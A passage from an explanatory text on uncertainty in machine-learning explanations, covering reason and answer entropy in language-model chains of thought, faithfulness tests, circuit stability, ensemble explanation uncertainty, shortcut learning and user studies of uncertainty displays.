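The entropy of the reasons depends on how finely one sorts them. If every difference in wording counts as a new reason, ten samples with the same answer will nearly always have a reason entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whatever the question.

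### Estimating uncertainty about the answer

Sampled answers also need to be grouped by meaning, since "28", "28 peaches" and "Steven has 28" are three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy does this before computing the entropy, usually by putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, point out that the method relies on token probabilities, which may not be available for commercial models. Estimating each group's probability by counting its samples avoids this but is cruder, because an answer with a probability of 10 per cent fails to appear in ten samples about 35 per cent of the time.

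Asking the model how confident it is takes only one run. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) tried this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, using InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of mathematical word problems and two of common-sense questions. They asked the models to rate their confidence in each explanation from 0 to 100 per cent, and to rate each step as well when the explanation was a chain of thought. The average confidence was 94.46 per cent. Those models are now old, but any score that is close to 100 for almost every question cannot help a reader decide which answers to check.

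A third measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer after writing its reasons. This can miss most of the uncertainty. In the peach example, the model will almost certainly answer 6 after writing "17 − 11" and 28 after writing "17 + 11". The measure is therefore high in each run, although the answer entropy is 1 bit.

### Estimating uncertainty about the reasons

Tanneru and colleagues also made one of the first attempts to measure how much a language model's stated reasons vary. They generated explanations for ten paraphrases of each question, and separately drew five samples at a temperature of 1. To compare two chains of thought, they used a second model to check whether each step in either chain had an equivalent in the other. The agreement is the share of all steps that have one. If two steps of a three-step chain and both steps of a two-step chain have equivalents, the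 agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. In their formulas, they call the average agreement "uncertainty", although a higher value means more consistent explanations.

This average includes all samples regardless of their answers, so it mixes the two terms of the chain rule. If half the samples answer 28 and half answer 6, agreement falls even when all samples with the same answer give the same reason. Comparing only samples that share an answer would isolate the reason term.

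Tanneru and colleagues report that correct answers come with more consistent explanations, but their significance tests give the claim limited support. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten comparisons between correct and wrong answers was significant at the 5 per cent level. For InstructGPT, four of the ten were, all on mathematics.

Da and colleagues compare the structure of the reasoning as well as its wording. Their method has four steps:

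1. Ask the model which sub-questions it needs to settle, and have it answer each one.
2. Have the model link these answers into a graph that leads from the question to the final answer.
3. Repeat this ten times for each question.
4. For every pair of graphs, compute the cost of turning one into the other, with lower costs for swapping steps of similar meaning. The variance of these costs is the uncertainty.

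Using the variance can make a model look more certain when its reasoning differs more between runs. Suppose the ten graphs fall into two groups of five, with identical graphs within each group and a distance d between the groups. The variance of the ten-by-ten table of distances is 0.25d². If every run reasons differently and all ten graphs are a distance d from one another, the variance is only 0.09d². The average distance would rank the two cases correctly.

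The graphs also show which steps are unnecessary for the answer. For example, a model asked what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia may explain what causes the seasons. Unnecessary steps raise the reason entropy without affecting the argument. Of the five models in the study, GPT-4o-mini produced an especially high share of them.

### Prediction sets that include the reasoning

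Neither of these measures comes with a guarantee. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, proposed one for stated explanations that works on an existing model without retraining, and a variant that tolerates noise in the question. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, then developed a method called CoRAP for models that write a long chain of thought before answering. It returns a set of responses instead of a single one:

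1. Sample a response, consisting of a chain of thought and an answer.
2. Keep it if its average log-probability per token is at least λ₁.
3. Stop if the best response kept so far has an average log-probability of at least λ₂ and the model gives its answer a probability of at least λ₃ after that chain of thought. Otherwise, return to the first step, up to a limit of 16 samples.

Li and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,500 calibration questions with known answers. A set fails if it contains no response with both the right answer and a valid chain of thought. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate α of 0.3. If the true rate were 0.3, the chance of 420 or fewer failures in 1,500 would be only about 5 per cent, so a result that low is evidence that the true rate is lower. They run this test on many combinations of thresholds, correct for the number of tests, and choose the passing combination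 that gives the smallest sets. With their default setting, the chosen thresholds have at least an 80 per cent chance of keeping the failure rate on new questions at or below α.

In tests on questions about images, using models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, CoRAP kept failure rates within their targets, while an earlier method, CP-Router, exceeded them in several settings. For arithmetic questions with a target failure rate (α) of 0.4, CoRAP's sets contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for CP-Router. The targets were lenient, however. In one experiment the sets averaged only 1.175 responses, but α was 0.7, which allowed failure on up to 70% of questions.

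The guarantee also depends on how well the test identifies valid chains of thought. Li and colleagues accept a chain if its ROUGE-L score against a reference solution is above 0.2. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For example, the reference "Steven has 11 more than Jake so add 11 to 17" and the wrong chain "Steven has 11 fewer than Jake so subtract 11 from 17" share eight of their eleven words in order, which gives a score of 0.73. Only the check on the final answer would reject this response. A correct solution that uses another method and different words could score below 0.2.

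CoRAP addresses the joint uncertainty, H(answer, reason), without splitting it. A set of three responses may contain three different answers, or one answer with three chains of thought. A user could tell these cases apart by counting the distinct answers.

#### Tracing a set back to the training data

When the original model's set fails on a test question, Li and colleagues also look for the training examples that bring the right answer into the set. They give each training example a Shapley value, as SHAP does for features. To compute these values, they score a group of examples 1 if a model trained on that group produces a successful set for the test question, and 0 otherwise. They then repeat the procedure on the reasoning steps in the most important examples.

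Retraining for every group would take far too long, so the method approximates its effect on the model's last layer. It estimates each example's Shapley value from 256 random orderings of the examples and subtracts a safety margin. It then selects examples, starting with the most important, until their reduced values total at least 1 − α. On arithmetic questions with α = 0.5, the most important example had an average Shapley value of 0.433 for one model and 0.356 for another. Fine-tuning on the selected examples usually brought the right answer into the set, while fine-tuning on random examples never did.

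The theorem behind this selection guarantees nothing in some cases. Suppose a model succeeds only if it has trained on both of two examples. Each example has a Shapley value of 0.5, so, ignoring the safety margin, the procedure could stop after choosing one, and a model trained on only that example would fail. The theorem allows for such cases with an extra error term, but here that term is 0.5, which raises the permitted failure rate from 0.5 to 1.

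These Shapley values are a kind of uncertainty attribution that scores training data instead of input features. The reasoning steps they score come from the training examples, so the values do not show which steps in the model's own chain of thought produced its answer to the test question.

### What varying or stable reasons can mean

A model's reason entropy can be high even when all its reasoning is valid. For example, adding 11 to 17 and solving x − 11 = 17 are both correct, and a model that uses both has a higher reason entropy than one that always adds. But Da and colleagues note that some of the routes to the same answer may contain inconsistencies or leaps in logic. When reason entropy is high, it is therefore worth reading one sample from each group to check for these problems.

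Low reason entropy can also mislead, because the stated reasons may not have produced the answer. A model might recall the answer to a familiar question and then write the same textbook derivation every time. Answer entropy and reason entropy would both be 0, but the derivation would be the wrong explanation in every sample. Da and colleagues found chains of thought that could fit this description. When a model is asked about the climate of a place with less than 250 mm of precipitation a year, it may give the answer, "arid", in its first step. They interpret this as a sign that the question was in the model's training data, though the text alone cannot confirm it.

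An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Lanham and others test this through early answering, in which they cut the chain of thought short at each step and have the model answer from what remains. If the answer is usually the same as with the full chain, the later steps probably had little influence on it. Tanneru and colleagues applied this test in 2023 and concluded that less uncertain explanations are more faithful. For chains of thought, however, they measured faithfulness only for whole datasets, and the pattern held for four of the five, so their results are little evidence about any single explanation.

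Da and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on five models, using groups of 20 questions. If uncertain explanations are less faithful, the correlation between uncertainty and faithfulness should be negative. The table gives results for Da and colleagues' graph measure and Tanneru and colleagues' step-agreement measure, on word problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).

| Model | GSM8K: graphs | GSM8K: step agreement | BoolQ: graphs | BoolQ: step agreement |
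|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Llama3-8b | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Phi4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Da and colleagues' uncertainty measure had the most negative correlation with faithfulness in only six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, although they claim that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Even at the strongest correlation, −0.43, uncertainty accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness, so a user could not safely infer that a model was following its reasons just because they were stable.

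Early answering is an imperfect test because a model may work out the answer to an easy question from the first step, making the remaining steps look unnecessary even if they describe the calculation correctly. Easy questions also tend to have stable explanations. This would make the correlations more positive, so the true connection could be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

### Looking for reasons inside the network

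Researchers can also look for the reasons in the network's internal activity. A circuit is a set of internal components, and connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a connection, researchers run the model on this prompt and on an altered one, swap the signal on that connection from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Large models have too many connections to test one by one. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that applies gradient times input inside the network, multiplying the gradient at each connection by the difference between the two signals. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does.

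Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Across three small models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

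Changing the settings had a larger effect. For one model on a task about comparing years, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so neither was clearly the better explanation. On the task of choosing between two names, the overlap was as low as 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, so the low overlap is mostly evidence that both are poor explanations.

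Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Better estimation can help circuits reach that minimum. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) weight each gradient along the path by how far the signal moves at that point, and get overlaps about as high as EAP-IG's or higher. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between random seeds for image classifiers, using 1,000 random deletions in each run.

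But some of the variation is real. Wu and colleagues found that differently worded prompts for the same task can activate different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for one grammar task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. A circuit averaged over both groups may describe neither, just as the average attribution (1.5, 1.5) described neither 3x₁ nor 3x₂.

Different circuits can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. When the team trained small models to follow two different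 rules, the same tests detected the difference. Judging by the overlap between circuits can therefore make a network's reasons look more uncertain than they are.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite result by varying the discovery method as well as the prompts. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small for the task of choosing between two names, and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between circuits was 4 per cent, and their behaviour agreed little more than expected by chance. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the model's behaviour on the task mainly in its early layers, and 44 per cent placed it mainly in the late layers.

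The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and two circuits at those extremes can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, pairs still differed in their main layers 27 per cent of the time. The two studies are compatible because one method applied to different prompts can find several versions of the same mechanism, while different methods can select parts of the network that do different things.

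## Using both uncertainties to judge a model's reasoning

The two networks from earlier compute logit gaps of 3x₁ and 3x₂, where x₁ is crowding and x₂ is dark staining. For a patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1, both give cancer a probability of 0.953, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If the hospital receives a slide from a laboratory that uses a paler stain, a patch might have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The logit gaps are then 3 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.5, and the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.21 bits.

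Predictive uncertainty on the familiar patch did not reveal this, because the two outputs were identical. The difference was visible only in the attributions, which were (3, 0) and (0, 3). This is the main argument for measuring both. Predictive uncertainty measures how much the networks disagree about the patch the doctor is examining, while explanation uncertainty indicates how much they may disagree about patches in which features that used to occur together no longer do.

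The problem also arises in real networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models whose predictions agree but whose attributions differ, and explains the difference by their hypothesis class, the family of functions from which training picks a model. An ensemble whose members share one architecture would miss this source of disagreement, so low explanation uncertainty within it is less reassuring than it looks.

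The warning can also be a false alarm. If crowding and staining vary together across all the slides the hospital ever receives, the two networks will never disagree. Explanation uncertainty does not measure how likely a new slide is to break that pattern.

### Measuring predictive uncertainty on altered inputs instead

A sceptic could object that the same warning is available without attributions, by lightening the stain in the familiar patch, running both networks on the result and measuring how much they disagree. This objection is largely right for gradient and perturbation methods, because they compute attributions by comparing outputs on altered inputs.

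Occlusion shows this most directly. Let x′ be the patch with feature i replaced by a neutral value. The attribution is Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), and its variance across the members is

Var(Rᵢ) = Var(f(x)) + Var(f(x′)) − 2 Cov(f(x), f(x′))

If the members agree about the original patch, f(x) does not vary, so the explanation uncertainty for feature i equals Var(f(x′)), the variance of the output on the altered patch. Removing the staining leaves gaps of 3 and 0, which have a variance of 2.25, so the score for staining also has a variance of 2.25.

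Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values with independently replaced features are all based on how a network's output changes when its input is altered. Prabhushankar and AlRegib also define a fixed network's predictive uncertainty this way, as how much its prediction varies when the input values change.

A sufficiently thorough test on altered inputs would therefore reveal most of the information that explanation uncertainty provides. The advantage of explanation uncertainty is that nobody has to choose the alterations, so the doctor does not have to suspect the stain in advance. A patch divided into 20 regions has over a million combinations of hidden and visible regions, but the attributions give only 20 scores, and the spread of each score indicates which regions are worth altering first.

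The sceptic's test is better once she does suspect it. It gives a probability for a particular patch, which is easier to act on than a standard deviation in logits. She can also choose a realistic alteration. An occlusion method might instead cover a region with a grey square unlike anything in the training slides, and the members may disagree about the square because it is unfamiliar. That disagreement counts as explanation uncertainty, although it has little to do with the reasons for the original prediction.

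The equivalence fails for methods whose scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it outputs. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an extra layer that passes its values on unchanged. Their outputs match on every input, including altered ones, but their attributions differ under LRP's epsilon rule because it loses some relevance at every layer.

### Four combinations of high and low

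Each combination of the two uncertainties calls for a different response.

| Predictive uncertainty | Explanation uncertainty | What it suggests | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The members agree on the answer and on the reasons for it | Accept the answer, provided the reasons are medically valid and separate tests have found no shortcut |
| Low | High | The members reach the same answer from different features, which probably occur together in the training data | Do not use the heatmap to locate the tumour; inspect the disputed features and test patches where they come apart |
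| High | Low | The members agree that the evidence is weak or points both ways | Collect a missing measurement, such as a sharper scan |
| High | High | The members have probably not learned how to handle this input | Defer to a person, and label more cases like it for training |

How to respond to high predictive uncertainty depends on its source. If the attributions are complete and barely vary, almost all of the predictive uncertainty is aleatoric, so more slides of the same sort would not help. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites similar advice for developers, which is to label more examples where epistemic uncertainty is high, and to add features or use more flexible models where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

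High predictive and explanation uncertainty do not always mean that the members lack training. Let x₃ be the amount of healthy tissue, and let one network compute 3x₁ − 3x₃ and another 3x₂ − 3x₃. For a patch where all three features equal 1, both networks give a probability of 0.5, so the predictive uncertainty is 1 bit and entirely aleatoric. The attributions still differ, because one network uses crowding as evidence for cancer and the other uses staining. More training slides might settle which feature matters, but the patch would remain ambiguous. It therefore helps to split the predictive uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts before choosing a response.

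"High" and "low" also need thresholds, but no natural ones exist, since entropy is measured in bits and the spread of attributions in logits. A hospital could set each threshold so that a fixed share of its validation cases exceeds it, and choose that share based on how many cases its pathologists have time to review.

When the uncertainty is epistemic, software can suggest what to measure. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, search for changes in feature values that would make a prediction more certain. Their method replaces the single probability with an interval. It calibrates the classifier's score on held-out cases twice, once as if the new case were positive and once as if it were negative, and the two results are the ends of the interval. A wide interval means high epistemic uncertainty. The method also condenses the interval into one probability:

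P = P_high / (1 − P_low + P_high)

An interval from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a probability of 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An ensured explanation names a feature change that would narrow the interval, and these explanations are ranked by weighing the narrowness of the new interval against the new probability. They are useful when a patient's value is missing or doubtful, because they indicate which measurement to take or repeat. If the recorded values are correct, knowing that different values would have produced a more certain prediction does not help.

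### Choosing an explanation by the type of predictive uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure that uses only predictive uncertainty to decide what a user should see:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks relevant training.
2. Otherwise, if aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, which here is the nearest training example with a different label from the prediction.
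3. If both are low, show SHAP scores.

The reasoning is that high aleatoric uncertainty occurs where the classes are mixed together. An example from another class is then close by, and a small change in the input may alter the SHAP scores a lot. They measure that instability as

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the vector of SHAP scores. They suggest estimating the maximum from 30 inputs x′ within a distance of 0.1 from x.

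They tested both ideas on ten tabular datasets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. One uses the nearest training examples, another uses the distance to the centre of each class, and the third applies the entropy split for ensembles to a random forest. The table gives their rank correlations with aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the datasets.

| Uncertainty estimate | Distance to the counterfactual | Instability of SHAP, all cases | Instability of SHAP, without the 30% highest in epistemic uncertainty |
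|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest examples | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Class centres | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble entropy | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The correlations generally have the signs Zhu and colleagues expected, but the strongest result is close to true by definition. An estimate based on nearest examples is high when those examples have mixed labels, so an example with a different label must be near. The ensemble estimate is not tied to distance in this way. Its correlation with distance was weak on average and had the wrong sign on two datasets, ionosphere (0.30) and glass (0.15).

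Leaving out the epistemically uncertain cases made the link with SHAP's instability clearer for the nearest-example estimate. On the wine data, the correlation went from −0.31 to 0.52. For the ensemble, the correlation rose on four datasets, fell on five and stayed the same on one. These results modestly support choosing between SHAP and a counterfactual, but they depend on which estimate is used.

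The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker because it consists of individual examples. In a dataset of glass samples, SHAP attributed the prediction with the highest epistemic uncertainty mainly to barium content and refractive index. On a plot of those two features, the sample lay far from the training data. The most uncertain handwritten digit had a counterfactual that made no sense. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the withheld explanations were worse in general.

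The rule also misses the case that explanation uncertainty is best at detecting. For the networks 3x₁ and 3x₂ on the familiar patch, epistemic uncertainty is 0 and aleatoric uncertainty is low, so the procedure would show SHAP scores without warning. L(x) would not reveal the problem either, because it measures how one model's explanation changes with the input, and both networks have very stable explanations. A procedure that also measured how much attributions differ between members could withhold the explanation while still giving the answer.

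### Whether the two rise and fall together

Both uncertainties need to be measured because high predictive uncertainty does not always come with high explanation uncertainty. For complete attributions, the variance identity implies only a partial link, since epistemic disagreement forces some spread in the attributions and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Consistent with this, Shaikhina and colleagues found that uncertain predictions came with more variable Shapley values but not always with more variable SmoothGrad scores.

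Explanations of uncertain predictions are not reliably worse. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) added noise to the inputs of language models that classify text and measured the plausibility of their explanations, meaning how well the highlighted words match the ones that people consider important. More noise generally raised uncertainty and lowered plausibility. Across individual texts, however, the relationship between the two depended on the dataset. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, higher epistemic uncertainty went with slightly less plausible explanations once noise was added. On HateXplain and SemEval, it went with more plausible explanations, with or without noise.

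So noise can damage both on average even if uncertainty is not a useful guide to the explanation of any one text. Plausibility also differs from explanation uncertainty, because an explanation can match human judgement and still change completely when the network is retrained.

Errors have different causes, so a wrong prediction will not always have high uncertainty of both kinds. An unfamiliar tumour may lead the ensemble members to different predictions and explanations, which raises both uncertainties. But if a scratch looks like crowded nuclei, every member may give the same wrong answer for the same reason, and neither uncertainty rises.

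Under distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data, predictive uncertainty and explanation uncertainty can move in opposite directions. For the networks 3x₁ and 3x₂, the variance of the output rises from 0 on the familiar patch to 2.25 on the pale one. The attributions on the pale patch are (3, 0) and (0, 0), so their total variance falls from 4.5 to 2.25. It falls because the pale patch has no staining, so both networks give staining an attribution of 0.

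A low or negative correlation between predictive and explanation uncertainty is therefore not evidence that explanation uncertainty is useless. A better test would measure explanation uncertainty on familiar inputs and then check whether it predicts disagreement and errors on inputs from another hospital or scanner. The main argument for measuring both uncertainties depends on this test, but neither Shaikhina and colleagues nor the study of noisy text ran it.

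### When every member learns the same shortcut

Both uncertainties can be low while the reasoning is bad. The skin-lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues describe used ink from surgeons' markings as a shortcut. Suppose every member of an ensemble computes 6x₃ − 3, where x₃ is now 1 if there is ink beside the lesion and 0 otherwise. For a marked lesion, every member gives cancer a probability of 0.953 and attributes 6 to the ink, so the epistemic uncertainty and the explanation uncertainty are both zero.

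Measuring disagreement on altered inputs does not help here. If someone erases the ink, every member's logit gap changes from 3 to −3 and its probability from 0.953 to 0.047. The members still agree perfectly, and the predictive uncertainty is as low as before. The reversed answer exposes the shortcut, but only to someone who knows that ink cannot make a lesion malignant.

In the best-known Clever Hans case in image classification, Lapuschkin and others found that a classifier had learned to recognise horses by a source tag. Many of the horse pictures in the Pascal VOC dataset carried this same tag, a small line of text near the edge. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

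#### Domain knowledge

In both examples the heatmap would show the shortcut, but a person has to recognise it as one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, build this judgement into the calculation. They score each feature by its weight of evidence for a hypothesis h, such as melanoma:

log [ P(feature | h) / P(feature | not h) ]

The user can multiply each score by an importance factor before adding the results. For example, dense hair in a skin image may strongly affect the model's prediction but is medically irrelevant. If hair adds 2 to the evidence for melanoma and a smooth border subtracts 0.5, the total of 1.5 favours melanoma. Giving hair a factor of 0 changes the total to −0.5, which counts against melanoma.

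This works because the underlying model treats the features as independent, so their evidence adds up. In a neural network, hair may also change how the network responds to the border. If it does, deleting the attribution for hair doesn't show what the network would have predicted without the hair. To find out, one has to edit the hair out of the image and run the network again.

Experts can also reject a valid feature, as the insurer's data scientist may have done with past driving records. Her domain knowledge gave her a reason to suspect the records, but she still needed to test that suspicion.

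#### Interventions and altered data

An intervention tests whether a suspected feature affects the output by changing only that feature. Adding the feature often gives a clearer result than removing it. Erasing ink from a photo of a mole, for example, can leave a smear unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction might change because of the smear. If adding realistic ink to photos of harmless moles makes the network classify them as cancer, the ink is the likely cause.

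Interventions show that a network uses a shortcut but not how many patients it affects. To estimate that number, developers need labelled cases that break the usual link between the shortcut and the diagnosis, such as unmarked melanomas and marked harmless moles, or the x-rays without metal tokens. Agreement between ensemble members cannot replace the labels, because members that share a shortcut make the same mistakes.

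Developers who suspect a shortcut can also make the ensemble more informative. If they train some members on images without ink, those members have to find other features, and the attributions for marked lesions will vary. Explanation uncertainty would then be high where it had been zero. However, developers have to suspect the ink first, because they could not have detected the shortcut from the original explanation uncertainty.

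### What people do with the uncertainty

The responses in the four-way table depend on people acting sensibly on the uncertainties they see. In their review *Uncertainty in XAI*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) noted a lack of studies that showed people explanations together with the explanations' uncertainty. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers on explanations that account for uncertainty and found that most overlooked how people perceive and use the explanations.

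Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, ran one of the few direct tests. Participants had to accept or reject wines with the help of a system that predicted a quality score from five chemical measurements. The measurements were noisy, and the system's explanation divided the score into one subscore per measurement. The experiment compared no explanation with four kinds:

- ordinary subscores (the baseline)
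- subscores with their uncertainty shown
- subscores that gave less weight to noisy measurements and more to the others (suppression)
- suppressed subscores with the remaining uncertainty shown

Each participant used two of the five versions, for 15 wines each, and the analysis covered 131 people.

Showing the uncertainty did not help. Participants took 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3 and made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, which was not significantly different from the baseline's 12.6. Trust and confidence did not improve either. Suppression raised the number of correct decisions to about 13.9 without taking significantly more time. It also raised trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

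The benefit of suppression is less clear than it appears from these figures. Wang and colleagues kept the system's predictions good for every wine, so anything that made participants follow the system would have improved their decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI whether or not the AI was right. If suppression also does this, it could do harm when the system is wrong, and this experiment could not detect that harm.

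The uncertainty in this experiment came from the measurements, not from disagreement between networks, and this affects how an interface should present it. In a set of 12 interviews, one participant expected the uncertainties of the subscores to add up to that of the total. Wang and colleagues explained that the squared uncertainties add up instead. That rule is right for independent measurement errors but wrong for networks like 3x₁ and 3x₂. Their average attributions are 1.5 ± 1.5 for both crowding and staining, so the rule would give a total of 3 ± 2.1. The actual total is 3 ± 0 because both networks predict 3. An interface that shows both uncertainties would have to explain why the total can be certain even though the attributions are uncertain.

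The displayed uncertainty also misled some participants in the interviews. One man saw the uncertainty of the whole score, then saw the same uncertainty divided among the subscores, and concluded that the system was less certain than before. A woman thought that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the system gave it a subscore of −0.1 ± 1.0. She added 1 to her own estimate because the range included positive values. Others found the display useful. One said she had taken the uncertainty of the total for a random estimate until she saw which measurements it came from.

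Results for predictive uncertainty are mixed too. *Uncertainty in XAI* reports that people trust a model more when they learn it is accurate, and adjust their trust if it then performs differently. But the review cites a study in which explanations reduced trust when people saw the confidence of individual predictions. Lower trust is harmful if the model is right and useful if it is wrong, so a change in trust alone does not show whether the display worked.

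Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on what else people know. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single changed value with ones that give a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance on the system compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studied 131 medical students in Singapore and China. Explanations and uncertainty estimates made AI more usable, but the students still needed clinically relevant explanations and some context for the uncertainty.

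Another approach is to show people the evidence for every possible answer and hide the system's own choice. Le and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Participants who saw this display made more accurate decisions than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They were less likely to choose the system's answer when it was wrong, but also slightly less likely to choose it when it was right. This display could suit a patch with strong evidence on both sides, where a single heatmap for "cancer" would leave out the evidence for the other answer.

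People may also understand an uncertainty without knowing what to do about it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts staff absences. Participants questioned what they should do with the uncertainty it displayed, though one said they would plan extra staff when uncertainty was high. Nine wanted the forecasts explained. One of them wondered why the system could predict absences exactly on some days but not on others, and the answer to that question would be an uncertainty attribution.
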